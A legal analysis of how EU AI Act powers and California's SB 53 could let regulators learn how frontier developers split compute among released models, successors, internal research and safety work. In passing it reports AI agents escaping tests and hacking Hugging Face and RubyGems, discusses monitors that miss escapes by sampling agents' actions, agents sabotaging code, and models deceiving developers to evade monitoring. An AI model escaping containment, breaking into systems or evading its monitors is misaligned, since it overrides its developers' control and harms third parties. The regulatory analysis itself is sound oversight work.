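But the Commission concedes that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The lifecycle reading is also easier to defend for a model that eventually reaches the market than for one that never does. A company that releases a model will become its provider, and the AI Office can ask how it prepared. If the company only ever uses the model for research, the Commission has to explain why the exclusion in the definition doesn't apply.

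### When internal use could trigger the Act

The Act may require a company to do certain things before it releases a covered model. A separate question is whether using a model only inside the company brings it under the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, examines this second question in detail.

His main argument is that using a model for internal research can count as placing it on the market. A model can't do much research without access to code, chips and tools for running experiments. Once the company connects it to these, it has built an AI system. If staff in the EU then use the system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, a provider's model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for general-purpose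 models would therefore apply, even if no customer had ever used the model.

Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that using a model in one's own business is itself a "commercial activity" and so counts as placing it on the market. He finds this less persuasive because it would erase most of the difference between the two terms. He adds that excluding internal models would be strange, because the Act could then apply to a weak AI system used inside a company but not to the most capable general-purpose models there.

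The main difficulty is another sentence in Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. It excludes "in any case" a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this sentence overrides the one about building a model into a system.

Conversely, the Commission's guidelines list using a model for internal processes that *are* essential for providing a product or service as an example of placing it on the market. Whether an AI research assistant falls within the Act may therefore depend on whether AI research is essential to the company's product. A developer would say that its existing chatbot would keep working just as well without the assistant. The Commission could answer that the company's business is selling new models, which it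 can't make without research. Anthropic's calculation that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 would support the Commission's answer.

The Act's reach also depends on where a system or its output is used. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says a case "can be made" that the Act applies when a company deploys a system internally or when people in the EU use its output. A developer could weaken that case by keeping an AI research assistant away from its European staff, though sharing the assistant's results with them might still bring the system under the Act.

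The scientific exclusion would not cover most internal research either. Pistillo argues that it applies only to models built solely for science, and that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. To tell them apart, he proposes borrowing from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which counts work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under a similar test for AI, both scale and purpose would matter. But scientific projects can be very large, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, so a limit on scale would be hard to apply to AI.

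If a court accepted his distinction between scientific and product research, the AI Office could have better access to capability research than to safety research. The research he considers most clearly scientific includes two common kinds of safety research: experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. His examples of product research include more efficient use of chips. However, the exclusion would not cover a safety team's experiments on the company's commercial model, because the company did not build that model only for science.

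The July 2026 amendments added another power, Article 75a, but it is unlikely to yield much compute data. It lets the AI Office demand information about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, by simple request or by decision, even before opening an investigation. An internal research agent could be such a system. But the questions must concern the Act's duties for systems, and most of those duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A research team's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

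### The case that testing falls outside

The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and the break-ins by an Anthropic model both happened while the companies were testing their models.

Lawyers then disagreed over whether the Act applied. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation" and said there was no clear consensus on models still in testing. On this view, the Act applies to models once they are released, not while they are being developed. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Zhang Ying's commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. If a "provider" is someone who places a model on the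 market, and the definition of "model" excludes research models before release, then no duties apply to such models until they are released.

This release reading has the advantage of resting on the Act's articles, while the Commission takes much of its language about lifecycles from recitals. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, as a line of judgments cited by Pistillo confirms. The Commission can reply that the duty to notify is also in an article and can apply before training starts.

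The exception for real-world testing doesn't resolve the dispute. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how Article 2(8) applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits a planned exercise much better than an accident. Even if an escape counted as real-world testing, the Act would cover that event but would not necessarily give regulators access to the developer's research budget.

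The Hugging Face case may not settle the question for unreleased models either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. The involvement of a released model would give the AI Office a reason to ask questions even under the release reading. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

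The Commission has acted as though the Act covers testing. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an earlier incident, in which models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Commission's later requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that it reads the Act this way. No court had ruled on the question by early December 2026, and a company does not set a precedent by answering voluntarily.

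A court might well take a position between the two readings. It could hold that the duties bind a company only from release, but that the company must then show it had evaluated the model properly beforehand. The AI Office would then get many of the same figures, but perhaps months later. According to the documents that Pistillo cites, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. By the time officials received the data, the developer might already be using the next model for its research.

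### Four kinds of compute

The imaginary developer that uses 1,000 units of compute a month illustrates the effect of the dispute. Suppose it has one model on the market and is training a successor from scratch. Of its 250 units for capability experiments, 150 run the released model as a research assistant and 100 go to small experiments. Its 15 units of alignment research also use small models that it built only for research. The developer splits the remaining units between the released model and the successor as shown below.

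| Use of compute | Units | Covered if duties start at release? | Covered if duties start at pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, testing and serving the released model | 535 | Yes | Yes |
| Running the released model as a research assistant | 150 | Probably | Probably |
| Training and testing the successor | 200 | No | Yes |
| Small experiments, including alignment research | 115 | No | No |

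**Training a released model.** The EU powers cover this compute under both readings. Even if Article 2(8) exempted the training while it was under way, the company must include the training compute in its technical file once the model is on the market. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a provider may estimate the figure from its hardware or from the model's design, within a margin of 30%. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, so the AI Office may have to wait for those figures.

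**Running a released model as a research assistant.** The model is already on the market, so the AI Office doesn't need Pistillo's argument to show that the Act covers it. The exclusion for "purely internal processes" also fits poorly, because the same model serves customers. A developer could still argue that its duties concern only customers' use of the model. That would be hard for a signatory of the Code of Practice to maintain, because Measure 7.1 commits signatories to describe in their Model Report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories don't have to report chip-hours under this measure, but an official who reads that a model "assists with research" could reasonably ask how much it is used that way.

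Developers may also run an internal version with different training or fewer restrictions. The Commission would treat this as the same model if it came from the same pre-training run. Under the release reading, a company could argue that it had never placed the internal version on the market.

**Training a successor.** If the developer is training the released model further, the Commission regards the result as another stage of the same model, which is already on the market. The two readings differ most if the developer has started a new pre-training run, as in the example. The lifecycle reading covers the successor from the first day. The release reading excludes it until the company releases it or, if a court accepts Pistillo's argument, perhaps until staff begin using it as a research assistant.

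Measure 7.3 of the Code narrows this difference by committing signatories to describe the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that they intend to use to develop a model further over the next six months. The AI Office could use this description to ask about planned work on a released model, though it would be a weaker basis for questions about a separate successor.

Neither reading directly covers small experiments tied to no product. The Commission notes in its guidelines that smaller experimental runs may come before the large pre-training run, which is where a model's lifecycle begins. Many are also too small to produce a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough threshold is 10^23 operations, so a developer could use ten times that amount across 100 experiments of 10^22 operations each, and none of the resulting models would normally count as general-purpose.

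In this example, the AI Office could directly examine 685 units under the release reading and 885 under the lifecycle reading. It would learn a good deal about the next model from the extra 200 units. But neither total includes the 15 units of alignment research, so officials who calculated the narrowest safety share from covered compute alone would get zero.

### Asking about excluded work

The AI Office may still be able to request a figure for the computing power used on excluded work. Article 91 covers information necessary to assess a provider's compliance, and does not require every fact in the answer to concern a regulated activity. Similarly, a tax inspector can ask about a company's exempt income to check that it has divided its costs correctly between exempt and taxable income.

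When the AI Office uses Article 91 to ask about a released model, it is applying the Act to that model, even if the answer includes information about earlier research. A developer would object that Article 91 is part of the regulation, which "does not apply" to research before release. That exclusion should stop the AI Office from demanding that the developer evaluate every prototype, but it should not put all information about prototypes out of the office's reach. No court has decided this point, and the argument works only if the AI Office can explain how a figure about the excluded research helps it assess the released model.

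It can do so fairly easily where two models share resources. In the example, the developer used 15 units on safety evaluations, 5 for the released model and 10 for the successor. A report of "15 units for safety evaluations" would give three times the actual figure for the released model. To check the figure of 5, officials need to see where the other 10 went.

The connection is also close when a developer relies on excluded research to defend a covered model. For example, a developer might claim that a safeguard works because it succeeded on small experimental models. The AI Office could then ask how many experiments the developer ran, how much compute they used and how many failed. A developer that cites the results as evidence of compliance can hardly refuse to answer on the grounds that the experiments fall outside the Act.

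A request for the total computing power used in all small experiments is much harder to justify. A developer could object that the Act excludes this work and that the AI Office would learn nothing about a particular model from the total. If the developer has signed the Code, the AI Office could instead cite the commitment to give safety staff enough resources, but that commitment is only indirectly linked to the total, and the request might not satisfy the necessity test.

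The AI Office could reduce these objections by asking for less detail. It might request a full breakdown for the released model and a single figure for "all other research", with no project names or results. The developer would have to disclose the total of 115 units, but not what it was investigating. The developer might choose to report the 15 units of alignment research separately, since leaving them in the total would make its safety programme look smaller than it was.

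## What would an Article 92 evaluation add?

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a developer's model, in addition to questioning the developer under Article 91. The AI Act calls this test an evaluation, and officials or the experts they appoint carry it out by working with the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description.

An evaluation probably wouldn't reveal how a developer splits its compute, because Article 92 gives access to a model, not the company's usage records. But it could reveal whether the developer gave its own safety tests enough compute. That finding would help the AI Office justify requesting the records under Article 91.

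### Compliance and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 92*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, lets the AI Office evaluate models on two grounds. The office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model classed as posing systemic risk to investigate the risks it poses at EU level.

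On the compliance ground, the AI Office must request information from the developer before it can evaluate a model. That information can be "insufficient" even if the developer answered fully and honestly. For example, a complete and accurate table of chip-hours can still leave officials unsure whether a model can break into a company network.

The information must also have come through Article 91. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their testing incidents, and Constantin reported that the AI Office found them insufficient. Because the documents were volunteered, that finding would not have justified an evaluation on this ground, but insufficient replies to the formal requests that followed could justify one.

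The systemic-risk ground requires neither an earlier request nor a suspected breach, so officials could investigate a model even if its developer had followed every rule. The article allows this "in particular" after the scientific panel formally alerts the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk. That wording suggests that the AI Office can also act without an alert.

This second ground gives officials a better reason to care about compute. If they are investigating whether a model speeds up the development of more dangerous ones, the amount of research the model does for its developer is part of the risk. Under Article 91, they would have to connect that amount to one of the provider's duties.

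On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board can advise against an evaluation but can't veto it.

The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access. The dialogue can cover the model's internal testing, the safeguards against systemic risk and "other internal procedures and measures" the provider has taken. These procedures include how an evaluation team applies for compute and who can refuse the request. Managers who explained them would probably mention amounts of compute. But the article doesn't oblige a provider to take part in the dialogue or hand over documents during it, so the AI Office would still need Article 91 to get the amounts in writing.

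### What the developer must open up

Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the details.

A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and set a deadline. The access may include:

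- the model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- internal access, up to and beyond every level that the provider gives its own employees

The access an evaluator needs depends on the test. An API is enough to ask a model a thousand questions. With the weights, an evaluator could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what it can do.

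The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the model can handle in a given time). Throughput matters because a test with too few attempts can miss a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 3% of attempts, a provider that tries ten times has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one success, while an evaluator who tries 200 times has a 99.8% chance. If the provider allowed the evaluator only a few attempts an hour, the official test could be as weak as the provider's own.

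The AI Office would learn for itself how much compute an adequate test takes. In this example, the evaluator needed about twenty times as much as the developer had used. Officials could then ask the developer why it had stopped at ten attempts, and whether its evaluation team had wanted more.

Two other provisions are less useful for obtaining compute data than they look. One lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops a developer from reading the evaluators' questions and preparing for them, but it does not entitle officials to see the developer's other logs.

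The other concerns information shared in real time or nearly so, for which the Commission defines "the methods and duration". This provision belongs to an article on how documents and data are sent to and from the Commission. It doesn't entitle the AI Office to new data, such as a live feed of how busy each cluster is. If the office were already entitled to monthly compute figures, it could perhaps receive them as a feed.

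### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list after a public call, take them directly from the scientific panel or hire them through an EU contracting procedure. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission and any contracts with AI providers over at least the past 12 months.

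These checks could rule out some of the people best able to do the work. Christoph says the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff, and many of them gained their experience by working with developers. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic's internal data. A recent contract wouldn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission would have to weigh it. A developer could also raise it, because the final regulation lets providers submit "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence.

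### The objection that access is unlimited

In its April 2026 response to the draft regulation, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, objected that the Commission had given itself "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate access". It wanted the Commission to access models only as a last resort, when documents and other information are insufficient, and then preferably through an API. It argued that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws and would expose trade secrets. It also warned that switching off logs would conflict with the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, and suggested controlled test environments instead.

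The Commission changed several of the provisions that worried the industry. PPC Land (2026) quoted the March draft at length, so the two versions can be compared.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access | Listed as one form of access | Access "may include but is not limited to" it |
| Limit on access | None mentioned by CCIA Europe or PPC Land | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
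| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable it |
| Real-time information | Commission defines the method | Commission defines it but may invite the provider to propose another |
| Experts' contracts | With the provider, over the previous 12 months | With any provider, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

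The final text requires access to be appropriate and confines the Commission to the elements of the model "which are necessary" for the evaluation, so "unlimited" is not a fair description. CCIA Europe still has reason to be unhappy, because the wording on employee-level access became broader and the Commission did not make API access the default. The call for a last resort has some support in Article 92's compliance ground, which applies only when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, but none in the systemic-risk ground.

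Another industry group, AI & Partners, criticised employee-level access as an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land. This is a problem for compute data because any engineer at one company might be able to open a dashboard of every job on the cluster, while at another only a few infrastructure managers can. The words "all levels" help the AI Office with the second company because they cover managers' access. But they could also lead developers to restrict the dashboard to employees who need it.

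CCIA Europe argued that an implementing regulation can't extend the powers in the law it implements. It made this argument about a different provision, which allows the Commission to take urgent measures against a model, but the principle is well established in EU law and applies equally to access. If Article 92 gives access only to a model, the Commission could not use its own regulation to give itself access to the company's records.

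### Do usage records count as part of the model?

The AI Office's best argument starts with the hosting infrastructure, which the regulation expressly allows it to access. A model runs on clusters of chips, and an engineer who manages a cluster can usually see every job on it. An official with the same access would see the same jobs, which might include both customer traffic and research if the developer runs them on shared chips.

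A developer could object on several grounds. The regulation covers infrastructure "used for hosting" the model, which means the machines that run it and not necessarily those that train its successor. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and an evaluator testing whether the model can write malware would learn nothing about that from a list of other teams' jobs. A developer could also set the scheduler's permissions so that the evaluator sees only jobs that involve the model. The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but hiding unrelated jobs would not impede a malware test.

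A scheduler log is a record about a model, not part of it. Source code, weights and the system's state help determine what the model does, whereas deleting last month's log would not change the model's behaviour.

A court would be unlikely to find a second, broader right to information in Article 92(5), since Article 91 would then have little purpose. The Commission might argue that an evaluation covers information as well as access, because Article 92(5) says providers "shall supply the information requested". But Article 91 contains the same phrase, and the next sentence of Article 92(5) refers to "the access requested", so the legislators seem to have carried the wording over from one article to the other.

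Overall, the developer has the stronger case. Article 92's systemic-risk ground gives officials a wider purpose than Article 91 does, but narrower tools.

### An evaluator asks for the logs

Model M is the released model of the imaginary developer that uses 1,000 units of compute a month. The AI Office has asked under Article 91 how the developer tested the model for cyber risk. The developer replied that none of its ten attempts succeeded and that its team had "sufficient compute", but gave no amount. The AI Office finds the reply insufficient, consults the Board and appoints an expert. The expert asks for the cluster's usage logs for Model M.

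She could mean several things by that, and the AI Office's chances depend greatly on which one she means. The ratings are judgements based on the two texts, because no court has interpreted either.

| Logs requested | Compute they would show | Case under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own test runs | Whatever her tests use | Strong |
| The developer's evaluations of Model M | 5 units | Arguable |
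| Everything that ran on Model M | 605 units | Weak in a cyber test, arguable in an investigation of AI-driven research |
| The whole cluster | 1,000 units | Very weak |

She should be able to get the logs of her own runs easily, since she needs them to interpret her results. If the developer has disabled logging at the Commission's request, she'll have to keep the record herself.

She would argue that she can't reproduce the developer's earlier evaluations without knowing their settings, such as the cap on each attempt and the tools the model could use. That should get her the source code and settings for those tests. The developer could refuse to include the chip-hours, arguing that she can rerun the tests without them.

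The refusal would hinder the AI Office very little. Suppose her 200 attempts produce six successes. The AI Office could then send a second request under Article 91, asking how much compute was used in the original ten attempts and explaining that its own test contradicts the developer's result. The developer would find this request much harder to resist than the first, because officials could point to a specific failure that the compute figure might explain.

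The log of everything that ran on Model M would reveal more. It would show 450 units for customers, 150 for the developer's research and 5 for evaluations, so about a quarter of the model's running time goes to internal research. An expert investigating whether the model is accelerating AI development might need this figure, though one testing its hacking skills would not. The first expert could argue that hosting infrastructure includes the records of what it hosts. But a log that names the account behind each job wouldn't show how much of the research concerns safety rather than capabilities unless staff had tagged their work.

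The remaining 395 units went to training, small experiments and misuse filters. To see them, she would need the whole cluster's log, which mostly concerns other models, and she would have no good reason to request it under Article 92. If the AI Office wants the total, Article 91 is the better tool, particularly for a developer that has signed the Code of Practice.

### The inspections that Article 92 leaves out

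EU competition law gives the Commission a more direct way to get company records. Under Regulation 1/2003, its officials can enter a company's premises, examine its books and other business records in any medium, take copies, seal rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines, and also lets inspectors require explanations of a company's organisation, IT systems, algorithms and business practices.

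A scheduler log is a business record, so an inspector with these powers could copy it if it related to the subject of the inspection. The evaluator in the example has no comparable right. Article 92 doesn't let her enter the developer's offices, interview its engineers or copy its accounts. It also doesn't let the AI Office order the developer to preserve records, which matters if the developer deletes its logs after a few months.

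The Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act shows how document requests and access to a company's systems complement each other. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation algorithm, ordered it to preserve documents about future changes, and requested access to some of its commercial APIs. Under the AI Act, the Commission can similarly pair an evaluation with an Article 91 request, but it has to rely on the developer to search its own files.

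### Can powers over AI systems fill the gap?

Since 27 July 2026, the AI Office has had its own powers to inspect AI systems, but not models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such system. The exceptions include systems in regulated products such as machinery, and some systems used by the police, banks and courts.

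The powers are in a new article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, and closely resemble those of competition inspectors. AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine "books, data and other material", take copies, question staff and seal rooms. They can also inspect remotely, order a company to retain data and documents, and appoint outside auditors.

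An American developer's most valuable records are probably in the United States, where the AI Office can't enter a building, but staff in a European office may be able to open them. After inspecting the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese scanner maker, the Commission demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court in 2024 to suspend the demand, and the court's president refused. The case concerned foreign subsidies and the ruling was only interim, but it suggests that a company can't defeat an inspection simply by storing its files abroad.

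The purpose of the inspection is a much bigger obstacle, because officials may examine only material relevant to enforcing the Act's duties for AI systems. Most of those duties apply to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed them until December 2027 or August 2028. The duties already in force include telling people that they are talking to a machine, which has almost nothing to do with compute.

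One exception is the amendments' ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. If a system can foreseeably produce such material, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. An inspector could reasonably ask how much of the system's traffic an image filter screens and how much compute the developer gives the filter. In the imaginary company, the answers would reveal part of the 10 units for misuse filters.

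The AI Office might open an inspection of a chatbot just to look for the company-wide compute ledger. Article 75a restricts the use of what inspectors collect to "the purpose of this Regulation". Because the regulation covers models as well as systems, the AI Office could argue that it may use a document found in a chatbot inspection to enforce the duties for models. It would still have to find the document legitimately.

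The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015). Before inspecting the German railway company over its electricity prices, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries. The inspectors found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission ordered further inspections based on them. The court annulled those orders. An AI Office that told its inspectors to watch for compute records while they checked a chatbot's image filter would make the same mistake.

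The procedural rules for these powers were also incomplete. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on a regulation about access to case files and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). An inspection doesn't have to wait for that regulation, but a company being inspected might argue that the missing rules weaken its rights of defence.

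### No evaluation announced so far

The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation by 6 December 2026, but it had prepared for one. Mätzler reports that the AI Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely candidates for an evaluation. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies about the testing incidents, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January.

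The Commission can evaluate a model without first opening formal proceedings, which are a step towards a possible fine. If it finds the companies' replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation of their released models. It may also be able to demand access to the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but that depends on the unresolved dispute over when the Act begins to apply.

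Evaluators in such a case would want to know whether a model can escape a closed test and whether the developer's monitoring would catch it. Compute would be relevant mainly to the monitoring. If the evaluators found that a monitor missed an escape because it checked only a sample of the agents' actions, the AI Office could ask the developer under Article 91 how many chip-hours it would have taken to check them all.

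## What can California's emergency office and attorney general obtain?

California's AI statute, SB 53, gives state officials weaker powers than the EU AI Act gives the AI Office, and has no counterpart to that act's Article 91 or Article 92. But the state's attorney general can also subpoena company records of almost any kind under a general power that dates from 1945.

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53, will probably not learn how a developer splits its compute unless the developer volunteers that information. The attorney general could probably get part of the split by subpoena, and has the strongest case for seeking it when the developer has made a public claim about the split.

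SB 53's heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained or begun training at least one model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. One model above the compute threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, but the reports on internal use cover only models above it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than the threshold to train.

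### What developers send to the emergency office

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's emergency office receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of developers' assessments of internal use.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four events:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
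- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

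The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. A developer could complete the form without mentioning compute. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

Few events qualify. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but an official from the emergency office told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the four categories didn't apply and that the breach might meet some elements of the fourth, on deception, but not clearly all of them.

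The reports on internal use are more relevant to the compute split, because they concern how a developer uses its own models. A large frontier developer must send the office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing.

Each part of that duty leaves the developer some discretion. The developer can summarize a 60-page assessment in a page of conclusions. "Any assessment" means the assessments the developer has made, and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of assessments or list what they must examine. The developer also proposes the schedule, though it has to be reasonable.

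Developers can't avoid assessments altogether, though. Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses and manages risk from internal use. If the framework promises quarterly assessments, the developer must carry them out, and it will have more to summarise than if it had promised one only for each major model.

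Compute could matter a good deal to such an assessment. The imaginary developer uses 150 of its 1,000 monthly units to run its released model as agents that assist with research. Its staff might conclude that the risk of these agents sabotaging the company's code is low because a second model monitors them. The reliability of that conclusion depends partly on how many of the agents' actions the monitor checks, and checking more of them takes more compute. But the developer could tell the office only "low risk, with monitoring in place" and leave out the amounts of compute.

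Cal OES has not asked for more than the statute requires. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for both kinds of report and quotes the statute's sentence about summaries, but doesn't specify what a summary should contain.

### Can the office ask follow-up questions?

An official can ask a developer how much compute its monitoring uses, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the developer to answer. The office must review incident reports from developers, though the law gives it no way to demand the information it would need for a thorough review.

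SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whether or not the statements are published. The prohibition would therefore cover a developer's voluntary answer to the office about compute for monitoring. This makes such answers more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against answering.

The office can't solve the problem by making rules either. SB 53 lets it adopt regulations only to designate federal laws or guidance on incident reporting that developers may follow instead of California's requirements. The office could add an optional field for compute to its portal, but if the field were compulsory, a developer could object that the office had created a new reporting duty without authority.

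SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to issue subpoenas, but an older statute might. Government Code section 11180 lets "the head of each department" in California's government investigate subjects within the department's jurisdiction and issue subpoenas to do so. The emergency office is formally part of the governor's office, but section 8585 of the same code gives its director the rights and powers of a department head. On a plain reading of the two sections, the director could subpoena a developer.

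It is less clear whether a developer's internal use of AI is within the office's jurisdiction. The office would point out that SB 53 requires it to receive summaries of the risk from internal use and to review incidents, and that preparing for disasters is its job. A developer would reply that the Legislature made the office a recipient of reports and left enforcement to the attorney general. The office's argument is reasonable for a subpoena about a reported incident, for example to find out how many of an escaped agent's actions the monitor had checked, but weak for one about the company-wide split of computing power, which no report to the office has to include. As of December 2026, the office is not known to have tried either kind of subpoena.

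The emergency office may also lack the staff to use what it obtained. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the office's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing. That money has to pay for handling the summaries and incident reports and for writing annual reports, and checking a table of chip-hours would add to that work.

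SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that developers design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The emergency office can currently verify little of what developers tell it about internal use.

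### What legislators removed from the bill

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given officials more information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis for a July hearing includes the bill's text and the amendments its author had agreed to. The committee's September 2025 *SB 53* analysis lists what legislators had since cut to address opponents' concerns.

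| Subject | July 2025 text, with agreed amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of internal use | Developer publishes them, with redactions | Developer sends confidential summaries to the emergency office |
| Schedule for them | Developer specifies it, in days, in its published safety protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Published safety document | Describes practices "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject |
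| Independent audits | Every year from 2030, with a summary to the attorney general | None |
| Incident reports | Go to the attorney general | Go to the emergency office |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general may adopt regulations | Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature |

No version of the bill required developers to report how they split their compute. Of the provisions that were dropped, the audits would probably have helped most in finding out. Auditors would have checked each year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, and the developer would have had to give them "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. If the protocol promised resources for safety testing, an auditor could have checked the compute records to see whether the testers had received them.

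SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required audits, created a state board to set audit standards, and let the attorney general request unredacted copies of records that developers published in redacted form.

A developer could argue in court from this history that the Legislature considered giving officials access to internal records, decided against it, and didn't intend the attorney general to get them another way. The argument has some force against the emergency office, whose role SB 53 defines in detail. It is weaker against the attorney general, because SB 53 states that the duties it imposes "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The deleted audits would also have been routine, unlike a subpoena, which is issued for a particular investigation.

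### The attorney general's subpoena power

Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta in 2026, can sue a developer for penalties under SB 53. He can sue if a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't give him any power to gather evidence before suing.

California's attorney general already has the same general investigative power as other state department heads, because he heads the Department of Justice. *Government Code section 11181* lets department heads inspect and copy records, require witnesses to testify, and demand documents "pertinent or material" to an investigation. They can also send interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient has to answer. If a company refuses, *Government Code section 11187* lets the department head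 ask a court to order compliance.

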